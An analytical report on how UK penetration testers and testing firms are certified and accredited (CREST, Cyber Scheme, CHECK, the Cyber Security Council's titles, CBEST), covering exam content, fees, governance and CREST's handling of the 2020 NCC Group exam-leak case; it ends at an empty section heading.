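CREST's 2024 revision of the Certified infrastructure exam added containers, which package a program so that it can run on any machine, and macOS. It also expanded the material on cloud services. None of these technologies was new in 2024. Because certificates normally last three years, a tester who passed the old exam at the end of 2023 could use the certificate until the end of 2026 without being examined on macOS or containers. More frequent exams could shorten this delay, but each one requires the tester to pay a fee and take time away from paid work.

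The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM Technical Interview Questions* (2026) has a category for "older technology", including WEP, an obsolete way of protecting wireless networks. Testing old content can be justified, because organisations keep old equipment running for years and attackers look for it. However, questions about WEP leave less time for newer topics. The list covers cloud services, phones and containers, but has no question about testing AI systems.

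Since 1 March 2026, candidates have had to take the technical interview without notes, because the Cyber Scheme feared that they would rely too heavily on AI. To be fair to candidates, it published all the questions, just over 100 of them. They can therefore memorise answers, so assessors have to ask follow-up questions to find out who understands them. The practical is still open book, but candidates may not use AI or report-writing tools.

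CREST's *CRT FAQs* explain that the exam machine has no internet connection, though candidates can upload their own files beforehand. This helps ensure that the result reflects the candidate's own ability, but it makes the exam less like the job, where testers can search for answers and download tools. An exam also loses value if its contents leak, as some of CREST's did. CREST now regularly scans the web for sites offering its material, according to its *CCRTM FAQs*.

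### From exams to professional titles

The UK Cyber Security Council, launched in 2021, awards four titles (Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered) in specialisms that include security testing. NCSC replaced its list of approved exams with these titles in November 2024. Team Leaders had to be Principal or Chartered by 31 March 2025, and existing Team Members had to be at least Practitioner by 31 March 2026. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* adds that anyone not already registered as a Team Member on 4 December 2024 needed the title before joining. One answer in CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives Principal as the minimum for Team Members too, but NCSC's Standard, which is authoritative, requires only Practitioner.

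Part A of an application for a title is the technical exam. An unexpired pass counts, so existing CHECK testers did not need to sit it again. Parts B to E cover non-technical skills. The applicant fills in a form with evidence from past work, then either has an interview with an assessor or supplies a written statement from an independent person. The interview covers some of what the practical exam leaves out, because the assessor can probe the applicant's claims and ask, for example, how they handled a difficult client. The value of a written statement depends on how frank its writer is.

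The Council licenses other bodies, including CREST and the Cyber Scheme, to assess applicants. The Cyber Scheme's assessors come mostly from industry and hold the relevant title themselves. They know the job, but they may work for an applicant's competitors or former employers. An applicant can take the exam with either CREST or the Cyber Scheme and apply for the title through the other.

The Principal title is an odd fit for a CHECK Team Leader, who has to lead. The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guidance for Professional Registration* describes a Principal as an established professional who contributes to jobs "whilst not necessarily leading them", and calls for evidence of leadership only from Chartered applicants. The customer record that NCSC also asks for partly makes up for this missing evidence.

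CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* states that title holders must still pass a recognised technical exam every three years, and that the Council expects them to complete 75 hours of professional development over the same period. A Team Leader who wants to lead both infrastructure and web application tests must keep up an exam in each.

The time spent on professional development probably costs more than the fees. The £1,600 Team Leader exam works out at about £530 a year. Professional development takes 25 hours a year, or just over three days. If the tester does it in working hours and the firm charges £1,100 a day, the rate one CHECK supplier advertises, the firm loses about £3,700 in income each year. The title also carries a charge, which the Council offered to pay for existing Team Leaders. According to the Cyber Scheme, firms no longer pay to belong to CHECK.

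It is unclear how many testers lost their CHECK status at either deadline. The Council's funding and the recognition of existing exams probably kept the number down. Firms with a single Team Leader had the most to lose. The Cyber Scheme said applications took around eight weeks and advised people to apply two or three months ahead.

### Should testers need permission to work?

Supporters of titles argue that employers and clients can't make sense of the existing certificates. The UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) described many qualifications with no agreed equivalence between them, and reported that most businesses struggled to identify people with the right skills. A common set of titles would let a buyer compare a CREST certificate with a Cyber Scheme one without knowing either exam. The UK Cyber Security Council (2023) also set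 out to keep a register, arranged by title and specialism, in which employers could look up practitioners by name.

The government consulted for eight weeks in early 2022 on whether the law should require any of this. It received 680 responses, 584 from individuals and 96 from organisations. Overall, 55% of respondents saw no need for government intervention, with 58% of individuals opposed and 56% of organisations in favour. The two groups split in much the same way over whether the law should recognise the Council as the body that sets the profession's standards, with a view to it overseeing regulation. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not reflect the views of the whole profession.

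Knowles and colleagues had found a similar division several years earlier. Many interviewees wanted an independent body like those for medicine or law, and cited the power to revoke someone's right to practise as a feature of such professions. These supporters were mostly managers. Practitioners feared that such a body would end up regulating security research, in which people look for flaws without a client, and that the UK would lose its lead in the field. Almost all interviewees opposed a new formal standard for individuals because they thought techniques changed too quickly to write down and the existing exam bodies were doing well.

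Respondents in 2022 also worried about fees, bureaucracy and barriers to entry at a time when employers were short of staff. Some experienced people had no certificates. The shortage is a strong argument against compulsory licensing, because excluding competent but uncertified testers would raise prices and leave some systems untested. It is a weaker argument against voluntary titles, which don't exclude anyone from the market.

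The government decided not to regulate for the time being, but said it might reconsider if too few people took up the titles. It also planned to use its influence as a large employer and buyer, which NCSC did when it changed CHECK.

In January 2026 the Cyber Scheme proposed going further by amending twelve clauses of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which a parliamentary committee was then examining. The bill would extend security duties to more companies, including those that run other organisations' IT. The written evidence proposing the amendments bore the name of the UK Cyber Security Council, but the covering letter came from Zeshan Sattar, the Cyber Scheme's commercial director. Under the amendments, IT service providers would have to manage security risks using staff "whose competence is demonstrated with regard to" the Council's titles, and regulated companies would have to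 use such staff to lead their response to a security incident. The regulators' inspectors would have to hold a title or be working towards one.

According to the letter, these amendments would not make any single certification route compulsory, but their wording is less clear, and a cautious company would probably read it as an instruction to hire people with titles. The Cyber Scheme also had a commercial interest in the amendments, because it sells exams that lead to titles and assesses applicants for them. It is unclear whether the committee took up any of the amendments. They would not have affected independent researchers, because they covered only regulated organisations, their suppliers and the officials who inspect them. The objection about barriers to entry would still apply, most of all to experienced staff without certificates, who would have to earn a title to keep doing their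 current work.

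## How CREST assesses testing firms

A testing firm decides how many days to spend on a job, who checks the report and how to store the client's data, even when its testers hold professional titles. CHECK examines those decisions only for firms that test public-sector systems. Any testing firm can apply for CREST accreditation, and its testers don't have to hold CREST certificates.

### How CREST began

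CREST says it was founded in 2006, while Computer Weekly's *How Crest is remaking the future of consultancy*, an interview with CREST's then president Ian Glover, gives late 2008. Companies House's *Company Overview for CREST (GB) LTD (06024007)* supports CREST's date, listing it as a company without share capital, incorporated on 11 December 2006.

The later date probably reflects how long the scheme took to get going. In March 2007, TechCentral.ie's *Ethical hackers come in for tighter regulation* reported that accreditation would start in April. That September, an applicant quoted in Murray's *Re: CREST Information* (2007) complained that CREST had not replied to his firm since August. iTnews' *Inside Australia's CREST proposal* dates the launch to 2008, with 15 member organisations. Glover also left his previous employer in 2008, so the interview may have given the year he became involved.

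None of these early accounts lists all the founding firms. In 2007 the management committee included Paul Docherty of Portcullis Computer Security and Paul Vlissidis, whom TechTarget's *Paul Vlissidis* describes as technical director of the testing company NCC Group. By that September, CREST's website listed the accountancy firms KPMG and Ernst & Young as certified, according to a message quoted in *Re: CREST Information* (Felonious Fish, 2007). iTnews names Ernst & Young and the National Health Service among the members at launch. The health service mainly bought tests, and one of its staff advised CREST, so it may have been an adviser rather than an accredited firm.

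CREST's founders wanted a quality mark that private customers would recognise. Vlissidis told TechCentral.ie that the industry had "no kitemark", the British symbol for a product that meets a standard. CHECK existed for government customers. In *Ethical hackers face new test*, a blog post on the launch, raesene (2007) argued that CHECK gave other clients little more than some comfort about trustworthiness, and that most would insist on contracts and confidentiality agreements anyway. McCune (2007), in *Re: CREST or TIGER?*, understood CREST as an expansion of CHECK for private companies. According to Glover, buyers also had no way to take action when a test went wrong.

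Some buyers distrusted a scheme run by sellers. In October 2007 one of them posted a comparison of CREST and Tigerscheme to the testers' mailing list and marked CREST as not independent of suppliers. Docherty (2007), who declared that his own firm was involved, replied in *RE: CREST or TIGER?* that CREST was a "wholly independent organisation" that made no profit, and that a panel of the largest buyers advised it. Not-for-profit status stops owners from taking money out, but it doesn't stop member firms from setting a standard that suits them. The panel was a better answer to that concern, though it could only advise. Member firms still have a large say. According to CREST's *About us*, they elect a council in each region, and the chairs of those councils sit on the International Council.

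CESG's part in founding CREST is unclear. *Who can you trust?* (Glover, 2016) says the industry set up CREST with the support of the UK government, but does not describe the support. CESG's best-documented role came later and concerned individual testers. iTnews reported in about 2012 that CREST had become CESG's official certification body the previous September, but this overstates CREST's position, since CESG also accepted exams from other bodies. The arrangement did not give CESG control over how CREST judged firms.

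### What a firm has to show

Every applicant must meet CREST's general requirements for companies, plus a separate standard for each service it wants accredited. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* covers nine services, including penetration testing, vulnerability assessment and incident response. CREST emails the standards to anyone who fills in a short form. According to Security Boulevard's *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (2025), the penetration testing standard has six parts, beginning with preparation, which includes contracts, confidentiality agreements and client briefings before the test. In July 2026, CREST added requirements for firms that use AI (CREST, 2026).

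CREST explained its expectations in most detail in guidance for an earlier application form, so some of the current thresholds may differ.

**Information security.** CREST asks how the firm protects, stores and destroys its clients' information. The firm can support its answer with a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but CREST's *Membership FAQs* allow a firm without one to show alternative measures. In the earlier guidance, CREST did not ask for proof of physical security at the firm's offices. CHECK is stricter on information security because it requires Cyber Essentials Plus.

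**Operating procedures.** CREST asks for the firm's procedures for contracts, quality control, complaints and conflicts of interest. Professional indemnity insurance, which pays out if the firm's mistakes harm a client, was the only item with a published figure. CREST rejected firms with cover below £500,000. Cover between £500,000 and £2.5 million counted as a "minor exception", and a firm could have no more than three of these across its application.

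CREST wanted template contracts and statements of work, not ones written for real clients. It kept them so that, if a client later complained, it could check whether the firm had followed the procedures it submitted. This gives clients a definite standard to hold the firm to, provided the procedures are demanding. It also gives the firm a reason to promise no more than CREST's minimum.

NCSC makes every CHECK firm follow the testing methodology it wrote, but CREST did not prescribe one, saying it wanted members to have some freedom. Its assessors looked for procedures to scope a job correctly, stay within the law, keep testers inside the agreed scope and protect the client's information. A firm could have these procedures and still test badly. CREST relied on the firm to use qualified staff and have one of them sign off the work.

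CREST doesn't require an accredited firm's staff to be CREST-qualified. Its assessors consider the team's skills and experience along with any qualifications, and try to make sure that it has enough competent people. This is reasonable, because some experienced testers have no certificates, and requiring them would let CREST sell exams to every firm it accredits. But a buyer who sees the badge on a firm's website can't assume that the person doing the test has passed a practical exam, and should ask.

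**Vetting and training.** CREST expected firms to screen their staff to BS 7858, a British standard for security screening that also covers contractors. CHECK testers need SC, which includes a search of Security Service records as well as criminal and credit checks. CREST also expected firms to train all staff in security, give specialist training to those who needed it, and keep records of all training. It recommended an induction for new staff and an exit interview for leavers, partly to remind them of their duty of confidentiality, but did not fail firms that had neither. Firms could use contractors for CREST work if the contractors agreed in writing to follow the firm's procedures.

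The firm pays its application fee at the start and sends in its evidence, which CREST reviews within six weeks. A firm that falls short can resubmit once without paying again. CREST used to allow 90 days for this. A rejected firm can appeal to a committee whose members it has agreed to. CREST's own staff assess applications, and under the earlier guidance they did not share them with CREST's councils, whose members work for the applicant's competitors.

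### What CREST checks in person

An assessor can tell from a firm's documents whether it has sensible rules, but not whether its testers follow them. CREST reserved the right to audit firms at their premises. Glover told Computer Weekly that CREST combined paper reviews with on-site audits and, where appropriate, technical assessments. He did not say how many visits it made or distinguish between services.

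CREST normally seems to have assessed penetration testing firms by reviewing documents. An older list of its procedures adds a technical test of skill with the tools for firms applying for vulnerability assessment, and a remote audit for security operations centres, which monitor clients' systems for attacks. It lists no extra step for penetration testing. CREST's fees were consistent with this, as it once charged £1,200 to assess a penetration testing firm, £2,400 for vulnerability assessment including the technical test, and £3,200 for an operations centre including the audit.

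So CREST required a demonstration from firms that sold scans but not from penetration testing firms, whose work is harder. The card industry's rules had the same imbalance, probably for the same reason. CREST can set up a network with known flaws and see whether a firm's scanner finds them, but to examine a penetration testing firm in the same way, it would have to watch a team for days and judge its decisions. CREST now charges £1,500 for each of the three services. It may have dropped the extra steps for the other two or spread their cost.

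CREST's published procedure also has no stage at which an assessor selects a completed test and reads its report. Firms may submit evidence of how they work in practice, with clients' details removed, and CREST suggests types of evidence without prescribing them. A firm could send in a real report, but would naturally choose a good one. The earlier guidance discouraged client-specific paperwork altogether. Confidentiality partly explains why CREST doesn't select reports itself. NCSC can make CHECK firms write its access to reports into their contracts, because CHECK customers are mostly public bodies. A bank might refuse to let an industry association hold a report on its weaknesses, and CREST can't compel it.

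CREST could get round this difficulty by asking clients for permission to read a few reports, or by sending an assessor to read them at the firm's office, though either would cost more than reviewing documents.

### Renewing each year

Membership lasts 12 months, although in 2007 the founders had planned for accreditation to last three years. To renew, a firm pays the subscription and confirms that it still meets the requirements. CREST reassesses firms "periodically" but does not state how often. Under the earlier guidance, a renewing firm also sent in supporting documents and signed the Code of Conduct again.

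Glover wrote in 2016 that CREST members underwent stringent assessment every year, but CREST's *Our Mission* calls renewal "lighter touch", which fits the current rules better. A light renewal makes sense for documents, which change little from year to year, but testers can change jobs at any time. Under CHECK, a firm that loses its last Team Leader has to stop CHECK testing. CREST accreditation doesn't depend on a named tester with a certificate, so a firm whose best people leave just after renewal might stay accredited for months before CREST reviewed its team again.

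### Pathway and Pathway+

In July 2025 CREST opened two preliminary stages, Pathway and Pathway+, for firms that aren't ready for accreditation (CREST, 2025). To enter Pathway, a firm provides basic details about itself and commits to the Code of Conduct. For Pathway+, it also assesses itself against the general requirements and one service standard. In return it gets a self-assessment tool, and may get mentoring from a member firm or a place on a government-funded programme in some countries. CREST expects firms to reach full accreditation within two years of recognition at Pathway+, or within four years if they start at Pathway.

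CREST's *About Membership* reports that firms that complete either stage are more likely to pass than those that apply directly, but gives no figures. The stages may help, but firms willing to spend a year or more preparing would probably have done better anyway.

The stages most obviously benefit a young firm with good testers and few written procedures. But a buyer may see CREST's name on a firm's website and take it for accreditation, when nobody outside the firm has checked its work or its procedures. CREST makes that mistake easier by promoting the stages partly as a way for firms to "showcase their commitment to high standards". A firm that sells scans as penetration tests could get the same benefit cheaply for up to four years, unless CREST polices how participants describe themselves.

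### What membership costs

CREST had 28 member companies in about 2012 and just under 200 around 2020, at the time of the Computer Weekly interview. Global Security Mag's *CREST appoints Nick Benson as CEO* put the number at nearly 300 in May 2022, and it has since grown to over 500. Glover said CREST had more applications in progress than members, which he took as a sign of how hard it was to get in. It could also have meant that applications took a long time.

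CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists three fees, before tax. A firm pays £1,500 to apply for accreditation in penetration testing. If it succeeds, it pays a one-off joining fee, which ranges from £1,500 for firms with revenue below £1 million to £25,000 for the largest, and then a yearly subscription of £7,500 (Access), £15,000 (Connect) or £26,500 (Enterprise). Access is meant for firms with one or two offices and one or two services, and Enterprise for multinationals with many of both.

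The table compares a firm of 5 testers with one of 200. It assumes that both apply for penetration testing only, that the small firm has revenue below £1 million and takes Access, and that the large firm pays the top joining fee and takes Enterprise.

| | Firm of 5 | Firm of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Joining fee | £1,500 | £25,000 |
| Yearly subscription | £7,500 | £26,500 |
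| Total in the first year | £10,500 | £53,000 |
| First year, per tester | £2,100 | £265 |
| Later years, per tester | £1,500 | £132.50 |

After the first year, the small firm pays about eleven times as much per tester. One CHECK supplier advertises a rate of £1,100 a day. At that rate, each of the small firm's testers has to work nearly a day and a half a year to cover the subscription, and each of the large firm's testers about an hour. A large firm that needed only the basic benefits could choose Access, which would cost £37.50 per tester and widen the gap. The joining fee favours small firms, but they pay it only once.

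The fees don't include the time a firm spends writing procedures and gathering evidence. A large firm probably has these already, because big customers ask for them. In a firm of five, a tester may have to produce them instead of doing paid work.

A firm of five with steady work can afford £7,500 a year. If it does 100 tests a year, the subscription adds £75 to the cost of each. For a single tester doing 15 tests a year, it adds £500, which is hard to recover from clients who choose on price. Before CREST opened in Australia, several small firms told iTnews, in *Commendations and critiques*, that they regarded it as a cost and that their repeat clients would not care about a certificate. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they may well have been right about their own clients. The subscription is harder on a new firm without regular clients, which needs the badge most and has the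 least money to pay for it.

Singapore offered small providers public money towards the cost of CREST membership, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CREST Singapore Chapter Established to Introduce Penetration Testing Certifications and Accreditations*. Small British firms pay CREST's full fees, but firms based in poorer countries pay half, with a revenue limit of £5 million for the discount on the joining fee and subscription.

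The best defence of the flat fee is that it keeps CREST independent of its largest members. If every firm paid £1,500 per tester, a firm with 200 testers would pay £300,000 a year, as much as 40 firms with five testers each, and CREST would be reluctant to expel it. Under the flat fee, 500 members on the cheapest subscription would bring in £3.75 million a year, ignoring discounts. One Enterprise subscription is less than 1% of that, so no single firm can do much harm by threatening to leave.

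Spreading its income across many firms protects CREST from depending on any one of them, but not from depending on the testing industry as a whole, which pays the fees and elects the councils. CREST doesn't mention this protection when it explains its fees. It says that the application fee pays for the assessment and shows the applicant's commitment, the subscription pays for maintaining and promoting the standards, and the joining fee contributes to what earlier members built. CREST also earns far more from approving a firm than from rejecting it. In the example, a failed application from either firm brings in £1,500, while a successful one brings in £10,500 from the small firm and £53,000 from the large firm in the first year. Salaried assessors may well ignore this difference, but buyers can't easily check, because CREST doesn't publish the share of applicants it turns down.

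A capped subscription fee tied to revenue could cost small firms less without making CREST dependent on large ones. CREST already uses revenue bands for its joining fee and could do the same for the subscription.

### CREST and CHECK compared

| | CHECK | CREST accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | NCSC, a government body | A not-for-profit body whose members are the firms it accredits |
| Who is assessed | The firm and each tester on a CHECK team | The firm, including its team's competence; exams for testers are separate |
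| Evidence required | Cyber Essentials Plus, security clearances, professional titles and a yearly management report | Policies, procedures, insurance, and evidence of staff skills and working practice |
| Review of finished work | NCSC samples reports throughout the year | No routine review |
| Penalty | Older rules let NCSC end membership; the current Standard sets no penalty | Removal from the register of members for a breach of the Code of Conduct |

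CREST can penalise a firm only if someone notices a breach. Its *Code of Conduct* (2022) requires firms to follow the code's intention as well as its letter, but without a routine review of reports, CREST has to rely mainly on complaints. Clients who can't judge a test are unlikely to complain about a poor one, and are more likely to notice a crashed server or a missed deadline.

The difference matters to councils, which may use a firm from either scheme for their health checks. NCSC may read the report of a CHECK test and send the firm criticism. If a council hires a CREST member outside CHECK, it can compare the firm's work with the procedures the firm promised to follow. But probably nobody able to judge the testing will read the report unless the council pays for a second opinion.

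## How CREST handled a leak of its examinations

In August 2020, notes on CREST's exams appeared publicly on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester testing company that belonged to CREST and employed the chair of CREST's British executive. CREST spent a year on the case and let the company keep its membership. Critics of CREST thought the process too secretive and the penalty too light.

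### Who runs CREST

Paid managers run CREST from day to day, and the member firms elect its five Regional Councils. Each council has up to ten seats, normally with no more than one person from any firm (CREST, 2025). Every member firm has one vote, regardless of size. Councillors serve three-year terms and may stand for a second, but must then leave for at least a year.

The managers have considerable control over these elections. They check nominees' experience before the vote. Afterwards the chief executive, with a senior colleague or the regional chair, interviews the nominees who won the most votes and can turn them down. A council decides on local events and spending, but on wider matters it can only make recommendations, which CREST may reject. The International Council, which includes the regional chairs, the heads of specialist groups and senior staff, is also advisory. Member firms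 therefore have less power over CREST than its elected councils suggest, which reduces the risk that the firms will set themselves an easy standard.

Members seem to have been more directly involved in running CREST at the time of the leak. *CREST appoints Rowland Johnson as President* (Lamandé, 2021) reports that the British executive, then called the CREST GB Executive, unanimously approved the new president. The executive's members also decided what to do about NCC Group.

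### Complaints and penalties

CREST has one Code of Conduct for firms and another for people who hold its certificates. Under the firms' code, a company must accept only work it is competent to do, and must warn a client in writing if the client overrules its advice in a way that would cause danger or loss. Some duties apply only to a "CREST Assignment", a job whose tender or contract names CREST. On such a job the firm must follow the methodology it gave CREST and tell the client what qualifications the testers hold.

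CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) has the same limit, because it defines a client as an organisation whose tender or contract referred to CREST. A buyer who chose a firm because of the CREST badge on its website, but signed a contract that did not mention CREST, may have no right to complain. Buyers can avoid this by making sure the contract names CREST.

A client with a complaint must first try to settle it with the firm. CREST's head of governance then investigates, and the chief executive oversees the investigation. CREST may demand documents and interview the firm's staff. It sends the firm an initial view, considers the reply and agrees a list of actions with deadlines. It expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. It can ask outside experts to review its recommendations, if the client and the firm accept them. The firm has to agree to the process at the start,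 which suits a dispute over a late report better than an accusation of serious misconduct.

For a serious breach, CREST can suspend or expel a firm, bar its staff from exams, refuse future applications, sue, or reclaim the cost of the investigation. It can strip an individual of every CREST certificate and bar them from its exams indefinitely. A firm facing suspension or expulsion, or a person facing the loss of a certificate, can appeal to the International Council. The managers who made the decision take no part in the appeal. Neither code sets specific penalties for specific breaches, so CREST decides case by case.

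Clients of firms in the Pathway and Pathway+ stages cannot use the complaints procedure. CREST tells them to settle complaints directly with the firm, but considers their feedback when it reviews the firm's progress. CREST forbids these firms to call themselves members and can remove their status if they do.

CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) sets out a separate procedure for exam candidates. They must complain within five business days, and an assessor who had no earlier part in the attempt may re-mark it. The *Certification Appeals Handling Process* (2026) then allows one appeal, which CREST itself decides.

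### The files and the investigation

Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reports that CREST at first said the files were mainly a member's internal training material, and that the small amount of exam material among them was out of date. NCC Group said the files were a mixture of its own old training documents and material that was unconnected to the company or wrongly attributed to it. CREST still updated the exams as a precaution.

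It is unclear who put the files online. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* attributes the posts to NCC Group employees, but PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody ever established who posted them. Employees may have written notes that somebody else later published.

Mark Turner, chair of the British executive and a director at NCC Group, stood aside from the investigation. CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. He reviewed about 400 files and found 25 with concerning content. He also interviewed 22 people in confidence, examined policies and ordered a detailed review of NCC Group's training material.

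The NCSC was also involved. Muncaster describes a separate inquiry, while PortSwigger says the NCSC helped with CREST's own. The leak mattered to the NCSC because CREST's exams were then one route to becoming a CHECK tester, so someone who cheated in them could have ended up testing government systems.

The investigator established the facts but did not choose the penalty. A panel from the elected executive, whose members came from other testing firms, considered his report and made the recommendations.

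### What CREST found

In its final statement, issued in August 2021, CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken the Code of Conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had discussed the exams improperly, and notes based on them had followed. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning that an employer answers for what its staff do at work even without knowing about it. It decided that the case did not meet the threshold for expulsion, but imposed new requirements on the company's security and processes.

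NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and said that it had already improved its processes. It also pointed to the findings that the activity had stopped by 2014 and that there was no evidence that the company had known of it or condoned it, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

Computing, relying on The Register's reporting, describes a note among the leaked files that appeared to offer readers a copy of an exam to practise on and advised them to speak to a line manager about booking it. If the note was genuine and meant what it appears to mean, at least one manager may have known about the practice exam. But a firm may legitimately build a practice network for its trainees, and NCC Group had said that some of the files weren't its own. Unlike outside readers of the files, the investigator could question people about such things.

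PortSwigger reports that CREST found no "anomalies" suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had benefited, but does not explain what CREST compared. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a modest advantage would be hard to detect. Suppose CREST compared pass rates, that 60% of candidates normally pass, and that a firm enters 40 people. About 24 should pass, but the number could easily be anywhere from 18 to 30 by chance. If leaked notes turned four failures into passes, the firm would have 28, which would not look suspicious. A firm could also have an above-average pass rate because it trains its staff well.

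Time had limited the harm, because anyone who passed with the help of notes in 2014 would normally have had to renew their certificate at least once before the files surfaced.

### Criticism of the outcome

Ian Glover, CREST's president, called the response "entirely proportionate". He told Muncaster that every member paid the same membership fee, whatever its size, a rule CREST had adopted when it was founded to avoid conflicts of interest. The rule kept CREST from depending on NCC Group's subscription, but a firm with many testers also buys many exams, and Glover did not address that income in his reply. CREST has since dropped the single rate.

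Equal fees also do not remove the panel's own interests. Its members competed with NCC Group, so they could gain from a harsh penalty. They might also have preferred a mild one if they suspected that their own firms' training material would not pass the same scrutiny. There is no evidence that either motive affected the decision, but CREST could have avoided the doubt by adding a buyer of penetration tests or a lawyer to the panel.

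*The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021), a satirical nomination from the security community's Pwnie Awards, mocked CREST for deciding not to publish the investigator's report after months of updates to members. According to the nomination, CREST's reason was the way the investigator had collected his evidence. That is a fair reason to withhold interviews that people gave in confidence, some perhaps about their own employer, but not to withhold everything else. CREST did publish a report of its conclusions in August, but readers could not check how it had reached them. An investigator who knows from the start that the public will want to read the findings can keep the evidence in a confidential file and write a separate report for publication.

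The penalty troubled people because, as Muncaster puts it, those who broke the rules went largely unpunished. Brian Honan, the founder of a security consultancy, told him that the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, companies and certification bodies to account. Honan pointed out that people in other professions can lose the right to work. Expelling NCC Group would have punished many testers who had nothing to do with events six or more years earlier, and disrupted clients who needed a CREST member. Action against the individuals would have been easier to justify, but the accounts of the case don't explain why so little was taken.

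The SANS Institute, which sells its own security certificates, declined to discuss the case but suggested that outside bodies should accredit certification bodies and audit them often. This is accreditation in the narrower ISO sense. Such an auditor would not have needed votes from CREST's members, though it would still depend on fees from the bodies it audited.

### Protecting the exams

Luckily for CREST, it had already stopped using the exam material in the files by 2020. Changing exams regularly makes old notes less useful, but a large firm can still collect new ones. CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025) lists "crib sheets from examinations" as a threat, along with people who sit an exam repeatedly to gather the full set of questions.

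The more versions an exam has, the longer a firm needs to collect them all. Suppose each candidate gets one of six versions at random, and every candidate from a firm writes down what they saw. The firm would need about 15 sittings on average to collect all six versions, or about 37 if there were twelve. A firm with 200 testers could reach either number within a few years, but a firm of five would struggle to reach 15. An exam body therefore has to retire versions before a large firm can collect the full set, and skilled people need time to write each new one. CREST draws its assessors from member firms, so some of the people who know the exams best work beside future candidates. Its policy also treats assessors who coach colleagues or mark their work as a threat.

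CREST moved the Certified practical to test centres in 2024. Whatever its reasons, the change should make copying harder because candidates no longer use their own laptops, but they can still remember the questions.

Glover also promised clearer guidance on training and said that firms applying for accreditation would have to make declarations about their training material. A declaration won't stop a firm that cheats deliberately, but if NCC Group's management really did not know about the notes, it might have prompted someone to look. Firms need the guidance because their best trainers have usually sat the exam themselves, and are allowed to teach the skills it tests but not the questions. Under the current code, firms are responsible for keeping exam content out of internal training and must report suspected leaks. The code contains no promise of leniency for a firm that reports its own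 staff, so some will be tempted to keep quiet.

In February 2024 CREST clarified in its code that people who prepare with unauthorised exam material may face penalties, which can include losing all their certificates.

### Investigating the next leak

CREST's staff would now handle a similar case, with help from only the assessors they need. Elected councillors would normally learn the details only if the staff recommended expelling a firm or revoking a certificate, or if CREST became involved in legal action. CREST's *Complaints Process Company* (2022) shows that a confidentiality rule of this kind was in force by March 2022. The rule keeps rivals from learning about a firm's troubles, but it also stops members and buyers from seeing how CREST uses its powers. CREST could publish yearly totals of complaints and penalties without identifying anyone.

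The staff who would investigate also have a different kind of leader. Glover, president for nearly 13 years, announced his retirement in June 2021, before the final statement. His successor, Rowland Johnson, had helped to found a security company and had sat on the British executive until 2020. In May 2022 CREST appointed a chief executive, Nick Benson, who came from a trade association for risk managers in finance, according to Global Security Mag. He now oversees complaints against firms, and has no background in a testing company that might influence him. But a council that includes members' representatives still hears the final appeal against expulsion.

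People with evidence of a leak now have a safer way to report it. Once CREST has appointed an outside investigator, its whistleblowing policy provides an email address that only the investigator can read. CREST may also consider anonymous reports, though the policy treats them as less credible. Reporting a leak publicly is riskier, because both codes forbid anything that brings CREST into disrepute and leave CREST to judge what does. A certified tester who posted evidence of another leak online, or wrote an article criticising CREST's response, could be risking their certificate.

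## How regulators and other countries adopted CREST or chose licensing

Despite the exam leak, UK regulators still require a testing firm to be a CREST member before it can work on CBEST, the test they introduced in 2014 for the country's most important banks. Financial regulators in other countries have since set up similar tests, and CREST has promoted its members and certificates to many of those regulators, with mixed results.

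### How a CBEST test works

CBEST is a threat-led test, meaning a long test on live systems that imitates the methods of attackers likely to target that organisation. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can ask for one as part of its normal supervision or after a cyber incident, and a bank can also propose one. Four parties take part:

- **The regulator** helps set the scope, comments on the plans, reads the results and follows up the repairs.
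- **The control group**, a few senior people at the bank, manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else there, including the security staff.
- **A threat intelligence company** studies the bank as an attacker would and writes realistic attack scenarios.
- **A penetration testing company** carries out the attacks.

Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator writes to the bank, which has 40 working days to respond. The regulator then identifies the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank lists the systems behind each service, and they agree what the testers should try to do to those systems, such as steal or alter data. Because the regulator helps set the scope, a bank can't easily leave out an embarrassing system.

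The intelligence company spends about ten weeks looking for information that the bank has published or leaked. It avoids contact with the bank's own systems as far as possible so as not to alert the security staff. Real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, so the bank partly compensates by giving the company details of its systems. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and present it at a workshop with the regulator. If the intelligence company finds a serious weakness, it must tell the bank immediately. If the bank fixes it, the testers can simulate the old weakness so that the early warning doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

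The testing phase lasts about 14 weeks. For a destructive attack, the bank may let the testers reach the point where they could do the damage, but no further, and it can halt the test at any time. Afterwards the testers assess how well the bank detected and responded to them, and the bank plans repairs. The four phases add up to about 34 weeks, but the average test takes nine to twelve months. If two testers worked full time for the 14 weeks at £1,100 a day, the rate one CHECK supplier advertises, the testing phase would cost £154,000, though specialists probably charge more.

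The regulators pool the results to look for common weaknesses. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* reports 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, about 36 per test. This total doesn't show that CREST members are better than other firms, because no other firms may do the work. The article also quotes a critic who calls CBEST tests limited assessments of a single moment and would rather see them supplement automated testing inside the bank.

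### CREST's part in the test

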